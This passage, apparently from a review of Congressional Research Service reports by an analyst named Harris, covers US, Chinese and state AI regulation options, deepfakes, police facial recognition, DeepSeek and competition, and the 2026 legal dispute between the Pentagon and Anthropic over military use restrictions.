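China has made rules for particular technologies. Its 2023 rules cover deepfakes and public generative AI services, and since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content. Harris dates the labeling rules to March 2024, but Chinese agencies issued them in March 2025. Some analysts thought China's rules restricted its developers. Others thought they did little to protect the public and served mainly to show industry that the government wanted growth. Harris also stresses that the Chinese state can steer companies without written rules, by buying controlling stakes, subsidizing them or funding startups.

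### What Congress could do

Harris sets out four groups of options, which Congress could combine, as well as leaving things as they are.

Congress could rely on powers that agencies already have. In April 2023 the FTC and three other federal enforcement bodies said that existing law covers automated systems. That December the FTC accused the drugstore chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition unfairly to watch its customers. In a settlement, Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for five years. Existing law can therefore be applied to AI, but this kind of enforcement usually comes after people have been harmed.

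The extent of these powers is also unclear. The White House asked agencies in 2020 to list their authority over AI, and Harris found that few seemed to have published full answers. Congress could ask its auditors to find out. It could also have agencies explain how their current rules apply to AI, or divide responsibilities among them in one framework, as the government has done for biotechnology since 1986.

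New rules could require impact assessments, outside audits or labels on AI-generated content. Harris also describes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's 2023 proposal for an agency that would license the most capable systems. Some analysts feared that licensing would protect large companies by making it harder for startups and open-source developers to compete. This concern is a good reason to examine who would bear the costs of a license, but a rule that benefits large companies can also make the public safer.

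Congress could also support AI development by paying for researchers' computing resources, having NIST adapt its AI Risk Management Framework for small businesses, or creating regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a regulator exempts companies from certain rules while they test a product under close supervision.

The last group of approaches aims to align rules across countries. Compatible rules could make trade and joint oversight easier, but governments also worry about falling behind competitors. Harris describes principles and codes, most of them voluntary, that the OECD and the G7 group of large economies have agreed on.

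### The case for and against new rules

Supporters of broad federal regulation argue that it would make AI safer, guard against discrimination and settle who is liable when a system fails. They add that clear rules would reduce legal uncertainty and increase public trust, which would help innovation. Opponents say existing laws can deal with the risks and that it's too early to write good rules for technology that is changing so quickly. They expect new rules to burden small companies most, discourage experiments that might make AI safer and weaken the United States in its competition with China. Other analysts call the choice between regulation and innovation a false dichotomy and favor targeted, flexible rules that depend on the technology and its use.

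Harris gives each group about a sentence in the summary, but the summary is less balanced than this suggests. The only argument it includes from supporters is that regulation would help innovation. Their more basic argument, that regulation would prevent harm, comes later in the report. The summary also mentions critics who think the EU Act burdens companies, but omits those who think it protects rights too weakly.

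The sources are uneven too. In the main paragraph on supporters, Harris cites no advocate of broad regulation. The two footnotes there cite an international standard's definition of safety and Julie Heng's essay *Moving Beyond the Regulation/Deregulation Trap*, which, judging by its title, belongs with the analysts who reject the choice. The paragraph on opponents cites Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, who argues directly for restraint.

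The claim about China is weakly supported. Harris cites a Stanford report that China is closing the gap in model performance, which shows that the competition is close but not that regulation would decide it. Near the end, Harris notes that China has imposed many AI rules and still produced innovative startups such as DeepSeek, perhaps because state support offset the burden of the rules. This is some evidence against the simple claim that a country that regulates AI will lose the race, but Harris doesn't connect the two passages.

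Other parts of the report favor regulation. Harris quotes the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, as warning that "failure to regulate AI will harm the economy". The full report is therefore fairly balanced, but the summary, which is probably all that a member of Congress with five minutes would read, leans toward opponents of regulation.

### Federal and state law since June 2025

CRS doesn't appear to have updated the regulation report. The report's account of federal law is less outdated than its account of Europe, because Congress has passed no general law regulating AI. According to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft of one, the Great American AI Act, for comment in June 2026. The CRS brief on E.O. 14409 describes the draft as covering transparency, assessments and security testing for the most advanced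 models.

The larger dispute is now over state law. By late April 2025, legislators in at least 48 states had introduced more than 1,000 bills mentioning AI, and Harris reports complaints that differing state laws are costly for companies. That summer, 99 senators voted against a moratorium on state AI regulation, according to Jackson's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). Congress then left a similar measure out of the annual defense bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation*.

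President Trump tried another way in December 2025, with an order that directed the Justice Department and other agencies to act against state AI laws and threatened to withhold internet access grants. Legal experts quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* doubted that the president could withhold the grants, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to allocate federal money.

Harris describes California governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of S.B. 1047, which would have required safety tests for the largest models. In September 2025, after Harris's report came out, Newsom signed a narrower law, S.B. 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked executive order.

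## What do the reports say about deepfakes, facial recognition and AI companies?

Harris has also worked on the narrower subjects of deepfakes, police searches of face databases and AI companies. Most of these publications have co-authors, so readers can't credit their judgments to Harris alone.

### Deepfakes

Harris and Kelley Sayler, a CRS analyst who covers advanced military technology, first published *Deep Fakes and National Security* in October 2019. Sayler was originally listed first, but Harris was by the seventh version, published in 2023.

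Both versions explain deepfakes through generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator produces fake images, sound or video that imitate a set of real examples, and the discriminator tries to identify the fakes. After each round, the generator adjusts to make its output more realistic. This can continue for millions of rounds, until the discriminator can no longer tell real from fake.

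This also helps explain why detection is hard. A forger who gets hold of a good detector can use it as the discriminator for the next generator. Analysts cited in the report fear a "cat-and-mouse game" in which forgers quickly fix whatever flaws detection software finds.

The brief concentrates on threats to security. A hostile state could release a fake video of a politician to sway an election, blackmail an official who has access to secrets, or fabricate footage of American soldiers committing war crimes. Foreign intelligence operatives had already used fake photos on social media accounts to recruit sources. The brief also describes the "Liar's Dividend", a term from the law professors Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney for people dismissing genuine recordings as fakes. In Gabon, opponents of President Ali Bongo said a video meant to show his good health was a deepfake, and later cited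 it to help justify an attempted coup. Outside experts couldn't determine whether the video was real.

One report describes two DARPA programs for detecting deepfakes. Media Forensics, which ended in fiscal year 2021, looked for inconsistent pixels, violations of the laws of physics and conflicts with other information. Its successor, Semantic Forensics, looks for mistakes such as mismatched earrings, and aims to identify who made a fake and whether it is malicious. DARPA requested $18 million for Semantic Forensics for fiscal year 2024, $4 million less than the year before.

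Some analysts also wanted social media platforms to label or authenticate content, perhaps by requiring users to state where and when they recorded it. Others thought existing law was enough and warned that new rules could burden platforms and unconstitutionally restrict free speech. Still others thought public education mattered more than technical tools. The brief ends with seven questions, including whether platforms should have to label content and how accountable they should be for harm from deepfakes.

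The 2023 version adds new laws and budgets, and the example of a fake video from March 2022 in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell soldiers to surrender. The seven questions and the technical explanation are almost unchanged. The brief doesn't mention diffusion models, which many popular image generators used by then. These models start with random noise and remove it step by step. The brief still says that people can often spot deepfakes without special tools, with the earrings as the example.

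Congress first responded by funding research. The Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act of 2020 directed the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated content, and NIST to support work on the standards needed for detection tools. The act also covers "other technologies that synthesize or manipulate content", so it is less dated than the brief. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 ordered an assessment of the threat deepfakes pose to servicemembers and their families.

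The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a requirement the FTC enforces. Civil liberties groups object that platforms rushing to meet the deadline will also remove lawful material.

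The brief doesn't mention sexual deepfakes. It puts political forgeries first, and these are still largely unregulated at the federal level. Congress has not regulated AI-made media in campaigns, according to NOTUS's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren't Prepared*, and The Express Tribune (2026) described state laws as a largely untested patchwork.

The brief's list of harms also leaves out private impersonation. For example, faked audio of Secretary of State Marco Rubio deceived several officials, including foreign ministers, according to The Cipher Brief (2025), and labels on social media platforms would not have helped them.

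### Facial recognition

Police use of facial recognition raises a different problem, because the images are usually real but the people in them can be misidentified. Finklea, Harris and Kolker (2020) examined this use of the technology for Congress in *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Kristin Finklea, who coordinated the report, is a specialist in domestic security, and Abigail Kolker is an analyst in immigration policy.

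Facial recognition can verify a claimed identity by comparing a face with one stored image, as a phone does when it unlocks. It can also identify an unknown person by searching a gallery of images. A search is more likely to produce a false match because it makes many more comparisons. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. A stranger who picks up someone's phone will almost certainly fail to unlock it, but a search of 10 million photos will produce about 100 false matches.

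A specialist FBI unit searches for a "probe" photo, such as a still from a security camera, in the bureau's own photo system and in other federal and state systems it is authorized to use. The FBI's system returns a ranked list of 2 to 50 candidates. A search alone can't positively identify anyone, as the Congressional Research Service (2021) explained in a related publication, so an officer trained in comparing faces has to review the results by hand. At airports, Customs and Border Protection can search a much smaller set of photos, limited to the people expected on a particular flight.

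GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) reports that 20 of 42 federal agencies with law enforcement officers told Congress's auditors that they owned or used facial recognition systems. Manual review depends on the reviewers' skill, and a later audit found that several agencies hadn't properly trained their staff, according to Axios' *Feds need rules for using facial recognition tech* (2023). The auditors counted about 60,000 searches that agencies ran before requiring any training.

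NIST has produced the main public evidence on how accurate facial recognition is. In 2018 it reported that the best software failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photos, down from 4% in 2014. In 2019 it tested 189 algorithms for differences between demographic groups. When the algorithms compared one face with another, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. Many algorithms had the most false matches on African and East Asian faces, and on American police photos the false match rate was highest for American Indians. Rates of missed matches differed much less between groups, usually by less than a factor of three.

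These results are compatible because errors can be rare overall and still mostly affect one group. The 0.2% figure also comes mainly from good portraits, while police often have a blurred image from a ceiling camera. NIST also found that some of the most accurate programs showed hardly any demographic difference in searches, so the choice of software matters a lot. Axios reported that the technology had led to several false arrests, mostly of Black people.

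Finklea and colleagues raise questions for Congress about how agencies should define and test the accuracy of facial recognition, whether to support or restrict police use of it, and how to balance privacy against security. In their summary, reprinted in beSpacific's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, they also raise the questions of how agencies collect and keep images and whether agencies tell the public. An expert group had written guides on training and on taking usable photos, and Congress could decide whether such recommendations were enough.

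Another CRS analyst, Greene-Sanders, now covers facial recognition. In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026, report R48935), Greene-Sanders still says Congress may consider testing requirements for the systems federal agencies use, and warns that a careless definition could restrict harmless uses such as unlocking a phone.

### DeepSeek and competition

*DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service brief that Harris wrote alone, covers the Chinese company whose free chatbot app and R1 model alarmed American technology companies in January 2025. DeepSeek said it had built a high-performing model with less money and weaker chips than its American rivals. Harris reports that this led some people to question whether AI needs such large investments in data centers. But Harris notes that investors were still committing very large sums, including up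 to $500 billion for the American Stargate venture and about $207 billion in the European Union.

These figures don't settle the question. DeepSeek's best-known figure, about $5.6 million for its V3 model, covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The Stargate figure is planned spending on buildings and chips that would train many models and run them for customers. Cheaper training could also increase demand for data centers if more people then use AI.

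The Congressional Research Service (2025) also quotes opposing views about who controls DeepSeek. One is that its funding freed it from "the pressure of external investors", and the other is that it is "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". Both could be true, since a company with no outside investors may still depend on its government. Harris also reports concern about how DeepSeek's models handle politically sensitive subjects such as Taiwan. Some members of Congress had already responded with a February 2025 bill to ban DeepSeek's app from federal devices.

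The 2025 brief on competition and generative AI (IF12968), by Clare Cho, Ling Zhu and Harris, covers the structure of the American AI industry. FTC staff had examined part of this subject in a January 2025 report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to switch cloud providers and give the providers sensitive information about their partners. But the deals also gave young companies billions of dollars and the computing power to compete with the largest firms. Antitrust enforcers therefore have to judge whether a partnership has created a competitor or restricted one.

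### The government's dispute with Anthropic

Harris and Cho published the first version of their brief on Anthropic on May 5, 2026, while the company was suing the government. In July 2025 the Department of Defense had awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In later negotiations Anthropic asked that the military not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

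On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

The brief gives Anthropic's reasons in the company's own words. Anthropic considered current models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, said that using them this way could endanger American troops and civilians, and called mass surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. The brief doesn't explain why the Pentagon rejected the exceptions. Hegseth had justified the rejection when he announced the designation by saying that the military would not be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", as Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*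 (2026) reported.

The government's more practical argument, which Hegseth made to the courts, was that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic had provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). A supplier in that position could significantly influence what the military was able to do.

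But DOD could have dealt with that dependence by buying from another supplier, without declaring the company a security risk. A trade group similarly objected that the government was using the designation in a contract dispute when it should be reserved for foreign adversaries. The Congressional Research Service brief reported this objection in May, but the October update omits it.

The report presents both sides of the financial question. The $200 million contract was small beside Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $14 billion a year in February and more than $47 billion by May. Anthropic said the government was "harming Anthropic irreparably". The contract's value is a poor measure of the harm, because a ban on dealing with military contractors could cost the company far more. Anthropic put its lost business in the billions and said the designation had hurt its reputation before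 a planned first public sale of shares, according to Defense News.

The October 14 version of the Congressional Research Service brief adds a second clash. On June 12 the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer until Commerce lifted the order on June 30. Some analysts said the aim was to keep Mythos from the Chinese government. Others complained that the process was opaque and would make the industry harder to invest in. The shutdown also reportedly renewed efforts abroad to rely less on American technology.

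The update also corrects the date of a British government report on AI safeguards, from December 2024 to December 2025. It drops a question about whether losing Claude would make government services less reliable, including those that affect people's rights or safety.

The brief gives Congress three main options: investigate how far DOD's authority extends, pass legislation on sensitive uses of AI, or wait for the courts and the parties to resolve the dispute. Its example of a sensitive use is public surveillance, and neither the options nor the questions mention autonomous weapons. The brief also doesn't directly ask whether a company should be able to limit what the military does with its product, which is the central issue in the dispute. One question refers to "a company's efforts to maintain safety measures", which is much closer to how Anthropic would describe its conduct than to how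 Hegseth would. The brief's focus on innovation and competition may explain some of this, but a member of Congress who read only the brief would understand Anthropic's case much better than the Pentagon's.

DOD made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court:

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. §3252 | 41 U.S.C. §4713 |
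| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | Struck down, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
| Did DOD retaliate against Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |

The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court majority that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and causing an important operation to fail. The October brief gives the legal grounds for Lin's decision but not for the appeals court's, and doesn't mention that the appeals judges were divided.

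DOD can therefore keep removing Anthropic's products from its own systems. In September, it expected to finish moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argued the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Vincent reported in a later article for the news site DefenseScoop that a bipartisan group of former officials supported the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full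 court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.
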